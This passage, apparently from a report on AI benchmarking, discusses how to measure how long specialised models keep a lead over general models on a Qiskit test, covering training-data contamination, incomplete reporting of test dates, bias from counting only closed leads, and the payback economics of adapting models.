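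Catch-up times are easy to get wrong for other reasons. The Qiskit test is public and resembles the toolkit's own tutorials, so newer models may have seen the tasks in training, which may explain some of their improvement. Comparisons can also be hard to date. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they checked reported the test date, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on.

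Leads that general models have not yet closed cause a different problem, because they have no catch-up time yet. Suppose general models matched three specialised models after 5, 8 and 12 months, and two other specialised models are still ahead after 20. The average for the three completed cases is 8.3 months, but the median for all five is 12, however long the other two leads last. Reporting only the completed cases therefore makes specialised models' leads look shorter than they are.

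A specialised model can be a good investment even if general models soon catch up. If adapting a model costs $300,000 and its better answers are worth $50,000 a month, the adaptation pays for itself if the lead lasts six months. The developer may be able to repeat the adaptation on a newer base, so a re-run of the comparison should include both the old adapted model and a new one. If adapting each new base restores the lead, specialising still works, even if no single specialised model stays ahead for long.
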